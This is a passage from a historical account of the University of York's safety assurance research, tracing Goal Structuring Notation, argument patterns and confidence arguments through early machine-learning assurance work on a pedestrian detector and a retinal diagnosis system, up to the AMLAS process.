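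York published AMLAS as a separate document rather than as a new entry in the Body of Knowledge, and the March 2025 index does not list it, even beside entry 2.3. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *New assuring autonomy guidance website launched* (2022) announced a separate website on 21 February 2022, with an interactive version of AMLAS as its initial content. This second release may explain why the Centre for Assuring Autonomy later gave 2022 as the method's launch date.

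The Centre now maintains AMLAS, while the University of York keeps the Body of Knowledge and the demonstrator projects in an archive of the programme's legacy work.

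## York's earlier work on software safety arguments

The argument patterns and assurance claim points in AMLAS come from research, mostly for conventional software, that York began in the 1990s, long before the Body of Knowledge. Two of the six AMLAS authors, Hawkins and Habli, took part in the later stages. The University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering* gives 2001 as the year Hawkins first joined the university and 2005 for Habli. Tim Kelly, the central figure in this work, left York in June 2019, twenty months before AMLAS appeared, and is not one of its authors.

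### The origin of Goal Structuring Notation

In the mid-1990s a safety case was normally one long document that summarised and linked many others. For *Safety Case Development* (1995), Wilson, Kelly and McDermid studied industrial examples and always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument. The argument was often convincing once they had extracted it, but some of the reasoning existed only in the heads of a few key engineers. They worried about the cost of producing safety cases and about errors that engineers might introduce when later revising a case they could not easily follow, though they did not think that most safety cases were flawed.

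The York researchers wanted a clear link between the high-level argument and the evidence for it. Suppose a control system has two channels, and its designers argue that two are enough as long as they fail independently. The evidence is calculated failure rates and an analysis confirming that no common cause disables both channels. Without the argument, a reader of those calculations cannot tell why independence matters so much.

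Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) grew out of the ASAM-II project, in which York worked with Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register and others. Industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. York therefore combined a requirements engineering technique that breaks large goals into smaller ones with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a claim rests on data and on a reason for accepting that the data support it. GSN calls a claim a "goal" because of the requirements technique. In the 1995 version, a goal was a requirement, target or constraint for the system to meet. Lloyd's Register, whose parent charity later funded AMLAS, was one of the partners that ran the first trials.

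*GSN Community Standard Version 1* (Origin Consulting (York), 2011) set out a definition of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) that users from universities and industry had agreed on. The third version, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group published in 2021, still includes Kelly's six-step method for building arguments, taken from his doctoral thesis at York.

Wilson and colleagues had complained that teams often wrote the safety case after building the system, treating it as a matter of presentation. A better notation did not solve this problem. Thirty years later, Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still listed after-the-fact assurance among the weaknesses of current practice, along with confirmation bias and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. He argued that a better process would help more than new notations or tools.

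### What a pattern records

Engineers were already reusing arguments by copying text from one project's safety case to the next. *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (Kelly and McDermid, 1997) offered a more systematic way to do it. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid explain the problems with copying. A copied argument may not suit the new system, and if somebody later finds a fault in it, it is hard to trace which other safety cases contain it. Copying also leaves no record of why the original argument worked.

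Kelly and McDermid based their solution on an idea that software designers had borrowed from architecture. The architect Christopher Alexander had tried to write down what makes buildings and streets pleasant to use. A good courtyard, for example, has a way through it, a view out and something to look at. Software designers had added a standard set of headings for explaining each design. Kelly and McDermid applied both the idea and the headings to safety arguments, and extended GSN with symbols for blanks, repeated claims and choices between claims.

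They thought it unsafe to publish the diagram alone. Each pattern also needed a written description of its purpose, the situations where it applies, the claims engineers must still support after using it, and the likely pitfalls.

Their fullest example is a pattern for showing that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", a widely accepted principle known as ALARP. It divides risks into three classes:

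- An intolerable risk must go. Engineers have to eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk to one of the lower classes.
- For a tolerable risk, they must show that the hazard is a necessary part of a useful system, that they have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that further reduction would be disproportionately expensive.
- For a negligible risk, they need only show that it really is negligible.

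The diagram contains all these claims, with a context element for the definition of each class. According to the written description, the three definitions must together cover every possible level of risk. Otherwise, a hazard outside all three could go untreated even though the diagram looked complete. The description also includes a warning that a team with no agreed stopping point may put far more effort into one risk than into another of the same level.

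Kelly's first catalogue contained useful fragments of argument, but they were not connected to one another or specific to software. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2013), Hawkins and Kelly credit a later researcher, Weaver, with software patterns that fitted together, but criticise them for concentrating on known failures and leaving little room for novel technologies. Their own catalogue has five patterns, which engineers link to form a single argument about the software. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) reports two case studies in which York tried the patterns on real systems. Hawkins and Kelly say that such studies highlighted the patterns' benefits, though the evaluators were from York, where the patterns were developed.

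AMLAS has the same general design. Its top claim comes with an assumption similar to one in the 2013 catalogue, that engineers have correctly identified the hazards of the whole system.

### Separating safety from confidence

Evidence can mislead, for example when testers run their tests on the wrong version of a program or write tests that miss part of a requirement. Engineers used to address such doubts alongside the claims about hazards in a single safety argument. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed writing two linked arguments instead.

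A single argument could include anything with a possible bearing on safety, from a fault tree to a tester's training record. Arguments became long and rambling, with material included "just in case", and necessary claims went missing without anyone noticing. Reviewers had difficulty finding the weak points. An official review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had identified many of these problems in its 2009 report.

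Under the new scheme, the safety argument contains only claims about the system, its parts and their properties, and every item must have a direct role in showing how engineers control a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Assurance claim points, the black squares in the AMLAS patterns, connect the two. Each marks one of the lines in a GSN diagram, since every line stands for an assertion that could be mistaken:

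- A line from a claim to the claims beneath it asserts that the lower claims are sufficient to support the upper one.
- A line from a claim or strategy to its context asserts that the context, such as a list of hazards, is appropriate and trustworthy.
- A line from a claim to its evidence asserts that the evidence is trustworthy and adequate for that claim.

The confidence argument at each point must persuade a sceptical reader that the assertion is well founded. It must also identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits, and show that they are acceptable. A gap may be acceptable because evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the safety argument depends little on it.

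The example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument for it covers five hazards. One is hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which too much insulin can cause. A branch under this hazard leads to the claim that engineers have adequately reduced the risk of the pump delivering insulin the patient did not request.

If the engineers support this claim with software tests, they cite the test report in the safety argument and put a claim point on the line between claim and report. In the confidence argument, they explain why this kind of test suits the claim, and show that the testers followed the procedure and used the right version of the software. They must also list what the tests leave unknown. For example, nobody may have analysed the code for infinite loops, which could keep the pump running. The engineers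 then have to judge how likely such an analysis would be to find a loop, and how much that would weaken the safety argument. A separate hardware limit on the dose would make the gap less serious. If the pump has no such limit, they could add one, restrict how patients use the pump, find another source of evidence, or carry out the missing analysis.

The context needs the same scrutiny. The argument defines what counts as an infusion requested by the patient, but some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth. If the definition does not cover commands from an attacker, the tests might omit that case and still pass. A reviewer could easily skim past the definition in a conventional argument, but somebody has to defend it when it has a claim point beside it.

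The confidence argument also relies on evidence, which a reader could question. Hawkins and colleagues would stop justifying the evidence when no reasonable observer could deny that it counts in favour of the claim. They accept that a large safety case may have too many lines for engineers to defend, so engineers should start with those that matter most for reducing risk. In 2011 they had only "preliminary experience" to show that the separation made arguments clearer and shorter.

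In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020), Picardi, Paterson and colleagues cited the 2011 paper when they attached claim points to an argument about a trained model.

### The software safety principles

Claim points help engineers test an argument, but they do not determine what a software safety argument has to cover. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, set out principles for this, which they had drawn from existing standards and good industrial practice:

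- Engineers define software safety requirements that address the ways in which the software could contribute to system hazards.
- They maintain the intent of those requirements as they break them down into a more detailed design.
- They show that the software satisfies the requirements.
- They identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.
- They establish confidence in all of this in proportion to the software's contribution to risk.

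Hawkins, Habli and Kelly call this a "4+1" model because the principle about confidence applies to each of the other four. Their companion paper, *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), uses accidents and other cases to explain why each principle is necessary.

The clearest case is one in which the detailed requirements failed to preserve the designers' intent. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in heavy rain ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people. The designers had good reason to require that the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, work only on the ground. In simplified form, the software released the spoilers if there was enough weight on both main landing gears or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required the weight on both gears. That day the aircraft touched down banked to one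 side, so only one gear carried weight, and its wheel slid on the water without turning fast enough. The software met its detailed requirements, so a test against them would have found no error, but those requirements no longer matched what the designers had meant by "on the ground".

A 2005 incident on a Boeing 777 shows why engineers must also look for hazardous behaviour that the requirements do not cover. A unit on the aircraft had correctly stopped using a faulty accelerometer, but after a restart the software no longer treated that accelerometer as faulty. When the backup also failed, the unit went back to using the first accelerometer, and the crew received false indications and had to disengage the autopilot.

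Proportionate confidence can also save effort. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised protection system, so engineers needed less confidence in the software than if it had been the only protection.

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly built these principles into an argument pattern. Engineers start with each way the software could contribute to a hazard. At each level of design, they argue that the requirements preserve the intent of the higher-level requirements and that the design has not introduced new hazardous failures. They can use evidence from that level or a more detailed one to show that the software satisfies a requirement. A confidence argument accompanies the safety argument.

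Picardi and colleagues applied several of these ideas to machine learning. Citing 2013 work by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, they require ML safety requirements to preserve the intent of the system safety requirements. Stage 2 of AMLAS includes the same requirement. The combined score for the road-sign detector could fail to preserve that intent, as the detailed requirements did in the Warsaw accident.

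Picardi and colleagues also want ML safety requirements to reflect how the model contributes to system safety, and want verification to show that the model meets those requirements, not just that it performs well in general. These demands closely match the principles on hazards and on satisfying requirements, though the 2020 paper does not cite the principles where it makes them. The principle on hazardous behaviour is harder to transfer in its original form, because engineers applied it at successive levels of design, which a trained network does not have. Engineers can argue for confidence at the claim points, but they still have to decide how much confidence a given risk requires.

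### Safety arguments and prescriptive standards

Many industries certify software against standards that set out objectives, processes and techniques. Such standards preserve much experience, but Hawkins, Habli and Kelly warned that engineers can lose sight of their purpose and simply tick boxes. They compared their principles with three widely used standards, DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and the cross-industry IEC 61508. All three standards dealt well with showing that software satisfies its requirements. They also required engineers to trace detailed requirements back to higher-level ones, but put less emphasis on whether the detailed versions preserved the original intent. They were weakest on hazards that emerge during software design, because they treated safety analysis mainly as a task for the whole system.

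In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), the same three researchers and McDermid compared the two approaches by first building an assurance case for the software of an aircraft wheel-braking system and then following prescriptive guidelines for it. They concluded that the approaches complement each other. A team that follows a prescriptive standard can still use an argument to explain how its evidence supports the claim that the software is safe. The comparison was a worked example on one system, so it could not show which approach prevents more accidents.

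Kelly took a similar view in *Software Certification* (2014). He observed that some people rely on compliance even though the standards conflict with one another, while others build assurance cases but ignore the experience contained in standards. He called it sensible to combine the two approaches.

AMLAS resembles such a combination because it prescribes activities and also requires engineers to argue that the results are good enough. In 2021, however, machine learning had much less established practice than aircraft software, so more of the justification had to come from the argument.

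## The first argument patterns for machine learning, 2017 to 2019

York's interest in the safety of neural networks is much older than AMLAS. Kurd and Kelly published a paper on safety criteria for these networks in 2003. York's team later built on arguments about trained models that appeared between 2017 and 2019, the earliest of which came from the car industry.

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) sets out a safety argument for a neural network that detects objects in a car's camera images to help the car avoid collisions. NASA's *ASSURE 2017 Program* (2017) lists the paper as the keynote at a workshop on assurance cases that September, almost four months before York's programme began. Burton and Gauerhof worked for the German engineering company Bosch, according to their later publications. Burton was also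 a fellow of York's programme by November 2018, but there is no sign that York contributed to the 2017 paper beyond the paper's use of Goal Structuring Notation.

### An argument organised by causes of error

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann considered hands-off driving, in which a car cannot simply switch its computer off when a part fails. The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, still covered hardware faults and ordinary software errors. But two of its software checks, coding guidelines and measures of how much of the code the tests have run, reveal almost nothing about a network whose behaviour depends on its weights. The researchers therefore proposed arguing safety from "first principles", with compliance as only one part of the case.

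Their top claim was that "the residual risk associated with functional insufficiencies in the object detection function is acceptable". A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the function itself, as when the detector misses a pedestrian even though the camera works and the code has no bugs. The context for the claim is a set of requirements, such as locating people from a given distance and to a given accuracy, with limits on missed people and false detections. These limits can vary with the car's speed.

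The argument also assumes, for example, that the camera is sharp enough to show a person 100 metres away. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann recommended design by contract, in which a component guarantees certain behaviour provided that stated assumptions such as this one hold.

They divided the argument by the causes of poor performance, and turned each cause into a claim for engineers to support:

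- The training data reflect a well-defined environment, including dangerous situations that seldom occur.
- The detector continues to work as the world changes. The appearance of cars and pedestrians changes over the years, and drivers may behave differently around automated vehicles.
- It behaves consistently in similar critical situations. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet the network confidently gives a different answer.
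- It tolerates differences between the developers' computers and the car. An image filter that exists on only one of them may affect the output.
- It tolerates changes to the rest of the car, such as a new lens or a camera mounted at another height.

Each claim would need several kinds of evidence. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann suggested checking that the training data cover known dangerous scenarios, testing on real and synthetic images, and using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. They also wanted checks while the car is driving, since a pedestrian detected in one frame should still be there in the next. They did not think test driving alone could ever provide enough evidence.

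Engineers can use an argument by causes to decide where to look, but the argument is only as complete as its list of causes. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann based their early list on research from 2015 and 2016. They did not present the example as a complete safety case, and they expected much of the evidence to require entirely new verification techniques. A year later, in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Burton wrote that a perfect assurance argument would never be possible at design time, so developers would have to keep monitoring performance in the field.

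They also expected the first ML components in production cars to be detectors trained off-line, with other sensors to check their outputs. AMLAS focuses primarily on off-line learning too.

### Why a test result counts as evidence

Burton and Gauerhof returned to the subject in 2019 with a Bosch colleague and two York researchers, Habli and Hawkins. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* no longer gave each cause of error its own branch. It used a pattern from York's work on medical diagnosis, in which the central claim is that the model performs well enough. The causes of error now served mainly as reasons to doubt the evidence for that claim.

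Suppose a pedestrian detector passes 98% of its tests. Burton and colleagues wanted to establish when such a result justifies a belief about how the detector will perform on the road, and they used some simple mathematics to do so. Let M be the trained model and i an input, such as one camera frame. A(i) means that the input satisfies the assumptions in the contract, and G(i, M(i)) means that the model's output for that input meets the safety guarantees. Ideally, G would hold for every input that satisfies A. No real detector is that good, so the requirement becomes a probability above some threshold p. In slightly simplified notation:

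P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) > p

Engineers cannot measure this probability directly, because they cannot test every possible frame. They take a sample s and calculate a measure E(s), such as the proportion of tests passed. If they treat a score above some target t as sufficient evidence, they are relying on this implication:

E(s) > t ⇒ P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) > p

The test report does not establish the implication, so the confidence argument has to support it. Burton and colleagues broke this task into four claims. The sample must be able to reveal faults that would violate the requirements, and it must represent the inputs the model will receive. The score must demonstrably correlate with real performance. The result must also extend to the whole range of inputs, even where errors have unidentified causes.

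Burton and colleagues examined some of these claims for a detector meant to recognise partly hidden pedestrians, such as people behind a pushchair. They looked inside the network, whereas a conventional test would count its errors on images of such people. They trained SqueezeNet, a neural network, on street scenes and identified ten channels in its layers that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. On 383 test images from Munich, each of these channels was active for the lower body in 80 to 85% of cases. When the researchers masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian, the figure fell to between 5 and 25%.

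The researchers concluded that the network had become sensitive to particular parts of the body, which a simple count of errors would not have revealed. But the percentages do not show how many half-hidden pedestrians the detector missed, so the experiment points to a possible weakness without measuring its effect on safety.

Burton and colleagues also judged ordinary test sets against their four claims. A test set is likely to share the biases of the training data. Even if it represents normal traffic well, it may contain too few of the rare situations that matter most. Mathematical analysis of a network's robustness can search exhaustively around a particular image, but the result depends on which images the engineers chose. Burton and colleagues concluded that existing methods gave evidence "of only limited value for a safety assurance case".

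### The retinal scan system

The pattern they had adapted came from Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli, who published it in 2019 at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. York's programme funded the research, and all four later helped write AMLAS. The four researchers studied published medical systems whose developers reported that a model could diagnose patients at least as well as human experts. Their main example was a system from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

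The system analyses optical coherence tomography scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina. Hospitals now produce more of these scans than the available experts can interpret, and delay can cause a patient to lose their sight. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) describe how the system recommends one of four courses for each patient: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only.

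A segmentation network first converts the scan into a map that assigns every point to one of 15 classes, covering anatomy, signs of disease and faults in the image. A classification network then uses the map, without the original scan, to produce the recommendation and a list of likely diseases.

To train the segmentation network, eye specialists marked the tissue by hand in 877 scans, usually in about three of each scan's 128 slices. The developers then ran the trained network on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients. They used the resulting tissue maps, with a clinical label for each, to train the classification network.

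In a test on 997 other patients, the complete system recommended the wrong course for 55, an error rate of 5.5%. Eight experts from Moorfields assessed the same patients. When they saw only the scan, as the system did, the best two had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%.

### The argument behind the results

De Fauw and colleagues were writing for a medical journal and did not present a safety case. But anyone who concludes from such results that the system is good enough to use is relying on an argument, even if it is unstated. The York researchers wrote that argument down, with a single claim about performance at the top and the test results supporting it. The clinical setting, the benchmark, the model and the data provide the context.

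Picardi and Habli (2019), in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*, had already drawn a fuller version, using only evidence from the medical study. For the classification network, the top claim is that it achieves or exceeds expert performance, and two narrower claims support it:

- With only the scan to go on, the network matched the two best retina specialists and outperformed the other six experts.
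- When the experts also had clinical notes and a photograph of the back of the eye, the network was as good as the best five and outperformed the other three.

The results on referral decisions are the evidence for both claims. Context elements record how many scans the developers used for training, validation and testing, each expert's years of experience, and how the researchers decided what the correct referral was.

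A separate argument for the segmentation network includes the claim that its tissue maps do not depend on the make of scanner. As evidence, Picardi and Habli give scores of 99.21 and 99.93 for two different machines. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a system separates two groups, with 100 being perfect. This evidence fits the claim poorly because the groups are patients who need urgent referral and patients who do not, so the scores measure the performance of the whole system. Good referrals suggest that the tissue maps were usable, but no claim in the argument explains that step. Picardi and Habli also list 224 scans as validation data, while De Fauw and colleagues describe the same scans as the segmentation network's test set.

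Picardi and Habli saw that the arguments for the two networks had the same structure, and they drew it as a preliminary pattern with one performance claim, one item of evidence and six context elements. They suggested that developers and assessors should examine the links between these parts, not just the score. The SAFECOMP paper developed that suggestion into a set of issues for an assessor to raise and identified where the argument could address them.

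### Six questions for an assessor

The four York researchers raised these issues as further points to consider in making a compelling assurance case, not as faults in the medical study. De Fauw and colleagues had set out to measure performance, and they described a randomised controlled trial as a next step.

An assessor would want to know whether the study's clinical setting matches the place where clinicians will use the system. All the scans came from Moorfields, which has 32 sites and a varied patient population but also its own scanners and referral categories. When De Fauw and colleagues gave the original system scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose from the published 5.5% to 46.6%. A hospital with that scanner could therefore have bought the system and received wrong recommendations for nearly half its patients. After they retrained the segmentation network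 with 152 hand-marked scans from that machine, the rate fell to 3.4%, though this test had only 116 patients.

Comparing the system with experts raises a different problem, because the result depends on who the experts are and what they can see. The system's lead was clearest when the experts had only the scan. In practice they would often have the notes and photograph as well, and with these, five of the eight experts came close to the system's performance. Even with all the information, the experts agreed unanimously on only 63.5% of cases, so there was no single human standard to meet. De Fauw and colleagues judged both the system and the experts against a "gold standard" based on what the patients' records later revealed. Picardi and Habli also doubted whether equalling human performance should be enough, and left the question open.

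De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network that goes straight from the scan to the referral, and its error rate was 5.5%, the same as that of the two-network system. Two networks were no more accurate than one, but they have other advantages. A clinician can inspect the tissue map, and a hospital with a new kind of scanner has to retrain only the segmentation network. Picardi and Habli accepted that a visible map makes the system more transparent, but they marked that part of their argument as undeveloped because it was unclear how far clinicians would accept the display.

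The quality of the training and validation data depends heavily on how people labelled the scans. De Fauw and colleagues labelled the 14,884 training scans by combining an automated search of clinical notes with a review of the scans by ophthalmologists and optometrists. They labelled 993 validation scans more carefully, with three junior specialists grading each one separately and a senior specialist settling disagreements. An assessor might ask how many errors remained in the much larger training set, and which patients were missing from it. The team had excluded conditions with fewer than ten cases and scans too poor to interpret.

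The test data have the same gaps, because the developers made those exclusions before they divided up the scans. Even a perfect test score would give no information about patients with the excluded conditions. The 997 test patients were split almost evenly among the four referral categories, with between 230 and 266 in each, so a clinic with a different mixture could have a different overall error rate. The system never recommended only observation for any of the 252 patients who needed urgent referral, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of this error of slightly more than 1%.

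The learning process is the last of the six. The system combines the outputs of five segmentation networks and five classification networks, which the developers trained separately. De Fauw and colleagues found that larger groups of networks performed better, but that the gain from four to five of each was marginal, which is a good reason to stop at five. An assessor would expect similar reasons for the other settings and some evidence that the training software worked correctly. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann had already warned in 2017 that defects in open-source training libraries could weaken a network.

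### Five assurance claim points

The SAFECOMP pattern keeps the simple structure of the unstated argument and adds five assurance claim points, each with its own confidence argument.

Burton and colleagues explain what belongs at each point in their version for automated driving. They treat the choice of model and the learning process together. If one groups the six questions in the same way, they correspond to five points, and for the retinal system the developers would have to show the following:

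- Setting: the assumptions about the clinic are valid, including its scanners, its patients and its referral categories.
- Benchmark: a system that performs as well as the chosen experts, with the information they had, is good enough for its intended use.
- Model and training: two networks in sequence, trained in this way and with these settings, are suitable for the task.
- Training data: the 877 hand-marked scans and the 14,884 tissue maps are sufficient, in range and in accuracy, to produce a model that meets the benchmark.
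- Test data: the results for these 997 patients are a sound basis for a claim about future patients.

Burton and colleagues include a sixth point for the performance evidence itself, where engineers must justify inferring real performance from a measured score.

If the developers cannot give a convincing confidence argument at one of the points, they can look for more evidence or make a narrower claim. For instance, before retraining the segmentation network, they could have limited the claim to the make of scanner they had used for training.

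### What the pattern left undone

The York researchers described the confidence arguments only briefly. A team with 14,884 labelled tissue maps would learn from the pattern that it had to justify them, but would get little help with what a good justification should contain. Because the pattern applies to every system, it cannot specify whether the labels need to be 95% or 99.9% accurate.

The pattern also came from a single domain. Its developers thought it might suit other critical uses of machine learning, and the pedestrian detector gave this idea some early support, since engineers at Bosch could apply much the same structure to a very different component. But Burton and colleagues concentrated on the claim points for test data and performance evidence and did not build a full assurance case, so their study did not test the whole pattern.

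The largest omission concerns safety. The main claim was still that the model performs as well as a benchmark, and performance is an imperfect guide to harm. Some retinal diseases can destroy a patient's sight quickly if a clinic misses them, while others progress slowly, so two systems with the same 5.5% error rate could do very different amounts of damage. De Fauw and colleagues accounted for this by giving each type of diagnostic error penalty points based on clinicians' judgement, and their system had a lower average penalty than any of the eight experts. The York pattern allows a benchmark of this kind but does not require it.

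Picardi and Habli acknowledged that their assurance case for the retinal system did not directly address patient safety. In 2020, Picardi and colleagues revised the pattern to make the safety of the ML component the subject of the argument.

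## From a pattern to a process: the steps from 2019 to the 2021 guidance

Picardi and colleagues presented their revised pattern at the SafeAI workshop in February 2020. They pointed out that a pattern lists the kinds of claim and evidence a good argument needs, but does not specify which artefacts a particular team must produce, such as evidence that its data cover enough cases, or what work will produce them. The paper therefore included a development process alongside the patterns, with stages designed to supply material for the argument. Picardi and the same four co-authors wrote the AMLAS guidance with Yan Jia a year later.

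Four of the five stages in the process have the same names as stages in a 2019 survey by Rob Ashmore and two of the five co-authors, Calinescu and Paterson.

### The survey of 2019

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) reviewed the methods then available for producing evidence that a trained model is safe enough for its intended use. It covered the whole lifecycle, whereas most earlier surveys had covered one stage of development or one kind of model. For each stage, it set out desiderata, the properties that the stage's output should have.

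| Stage | Main output | Desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Data sets for training and verification | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate |
| Model learning | A trained model | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable |
| Model verification | A verified model and a verification result | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible |
| Model deployment | The model working inside a system | Fit for purpose, tolerated, adaptable |

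The properties of data and models are the same as in the Body of Knowledge guidance. A verification result is comprehensive if it covers every requirement and operating condition, along with the desiderata from the earlier stages. It is contextually relevant if the tests correspond to something the system will encounter. For a car, for example, robustness to changes in the weather is more relevant than robustness to changes in image contrast.

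A comprehensible result is one that people can act on. Ashmore and colleagues describe one method in which engineers tabulate a model's failures by their circumstances. The engineers might learn that the model misses white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads, and developers could then collect more pictures of such cars in that setting.

In the last stage, a model is tolerated if the rest of the system can handle its occasional errors. It is adaptable if it is easy to change, which includes having a safe way to install a new version, for instance while the car is parked, empty and locked.

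Completeness needs a longer explanation. Let I be the set of all inputs a model can accept. For a model that takes small greyscale images, I might contain every possible 256-by-256 grid of pixel values, nearly all of which look like random noise. Ashmore and colleagues pick out three subsets of I:

- O, the operational domain, contains the inputs to expect in the intended environment. A picture taken with a fly on the lens belongs here.
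- F, the failure domain, contains the inputs that may arrive when something else in the system has failed, such as pictures taken through a cracked lens.
- A, the adversarial domain, contains the inputs an attacker might supply.

A data set can cover O well and F hardly at all, so a claim that data are complete means little unless engineers specify the domain. Even then, they may be unable to prove the claim. Ashmore and colleagues listed 35 open challenges across the four stages, including measuring how completely a data set covers O or A and finding a verifiable way to generate samples for F.

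Like the Body of Knowledge guidance, the survey had no stage for requirements and no argument connecting its methods and evidence to a safety claim. Ashmore and colleagues did note that ML development has no formal, traceable way to break requirements down into detail, and that an early misunderstanding can produce a loss function that doesn't capture what people originally wanted.

Paterson and colleagues later wrote that the survey had provided "the initial basis for the development of AMLAS". This is the clearest published statement of the method's origin, but it does not rule out some influence from the Body of Knowledge. Version 1 of AMLAS refers readers to the Body of Knowledge for additional guidance on every stage except the second, ML safety requirements.

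### A claim about safety requirements

The main claim in the 2019 pattern was that a model performs as well as a chosen benchmark. The 2020 pattern replaced this with the claim that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in the defined operating context. Picardi and colleagues argued that safety engineers should derive these requirements from the hazards of the whole system, so a good average score was no longer enough by itself.

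Picardi and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies objects in camera images. Mistaking an adult for a child is fairly harmless, because the system still detects a person, but mistaking an adult for a tree could be fatal. A simple accuracy score counts the two errors equally. They recommend that developers train the model with a cost function that penalises the second error more, and report performance in a way that distinguishes the two.

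The new pattern has six assurance claim points, which cover the operating environment, the ML safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence. The requirements replace the benchmark, and the point for verification evidence resembles the one Burton and colleagues added for automated driving.

In 2019 the York researchers had said little about what the confidence arguments at these points should contain. They now supplied a general pattern for all six points, with the claim "{Activities} ensure {Desiderata} for {Artefact}". Engineers fill in the blanks and make a separate claim for each desideratum, supported by the activities that achieved it and the resulting evidence.

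Picardi and colleagues worked through the pattern for a trained model, using three of the survey's four desiderata and leaving out reusability as less relevant to safety. To claim that the model is performant, engineers have to show that they chose suitable metrics, that the model meets them, and that the training process and its settings contributed to this. For robustness, they have to show, among other things, that they have identified real situations in which the model is not robust, because a team that has found none may not have looked hard enough.

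This was a large improvement on an empty box marked "confidence argument", but the pattern is only as good as its list of desiderata. If the survey had omitted an important property of data, every team that took its list from it would omit that property too. The general pattern also contains two claim points of its own, so engineers have to defend parts of the confidence argument itself.

### Five stages in four lanes

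The process has five stages: requirements elicitation, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. The survey covered all but the first. Picardi and colleagues said they had derived the process from existing practice, after discussions with experts in organisations developing ML components for safety-related tasks. They then added the activities and artefacts that an assurance argument needs.

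Picardi and colleagues drew the process as a diagram with four parallel lanes. One lane holds the development activities, another holds the assurance activities, and the other two hold the artefacts that each produces. During model learning, for example, developers create and test models. In the assurance lane, other people examine how the developers did this and write the confidence argument for the model. Picardi and colleagues used separate lanes to indicate a preference for independence between the two groups, though they did not specify how independent the groups should be.

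The people responsible for assurance need records to examine, and ordinary ML development often produces few. Developers tend to adjust settings by hand until the scores improve. Picardi and colleagues considered this unacceptable for safety-related systems and introduced a development log, in which the team records each change to the training process, the problem that prompted it and the reason for the choice. If a model overfits and the developers respond with dropout, a technique that ignores a random selection of neurons at each training step, the log should contain both the problem and the remedy. Later readers can then see that the team noticed the overfitting and dealt with it. New team members can also learn from failed experiments.

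The three data sets in AMLAS also first appeared in this process, a year before the guidance. The assurance team gathers the verification data while the developers work and withholds them until the model is final.

During verification, the assurance team first translates the requirements into tests independently of the developers, which can expose unnoticed ambiguities or assumptions. It then tests the model on the withheld data, and it may also use formal verification to prove that certain properties hold. Version 1 of AMLAS includes the testing and formal verification but no longer names the independent translation as a task. The nearest equivalent to that translation is an earlier activity in which engineers validate the ML safety requirements.

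### The scratched lens

Picardi and colleagues illustrated the stages with short examples that start from an ordinary requirement and end with evidence. In one of the simpler examples, a component has to analyse scans from UK hospitals that use four models of MRI scanner, so the team should gather data from all four and check that the training set includes them.

Another example is the requirement that small scratches on a camera lens should not overly affect the accuracy of classification. An engineer cannot test this because "small" and "overly" have no definite meaning. Picardi and colleagues turn it into an ML requirement that accuracy must be at least 0.98 when the lens has a scratch of no more than 1 mm.

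The evidence comes from two kinds of work. Developers add artificial scratches to the training images so that the model learns to handle scratches. For the test data, experimenters scratch a real lens in a laboratory and take pictures through it. If the test images also had artificial scratches, the model might do well only because it had learned how the software draws a scratch.

In the argument, the example belongs under the claim that the model is robust. Adding artificial scratches supports that claim, and the score on the laboratory images would show whether adding them had worked. Picardi and colleagues describe how to obtain the images but do not report a score, because they did not carry out the experiment and use the example only to illustrate the form of the evidence.

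A team using this requirement for a real system would have several questions to answer, starting with why the limit is 1 mm. The survey gives a cracked lens as an example of the failure domain, and Ashmore and colleagues pointed out that the rest of a system can protect a model from some failures, for instance by rejecting images from a camera that fails its built-in test. The limit would make sense if the camera could reliably detect any scratch longer than 1 mm. Otherwise, the model would need some other protection from longer scratches.

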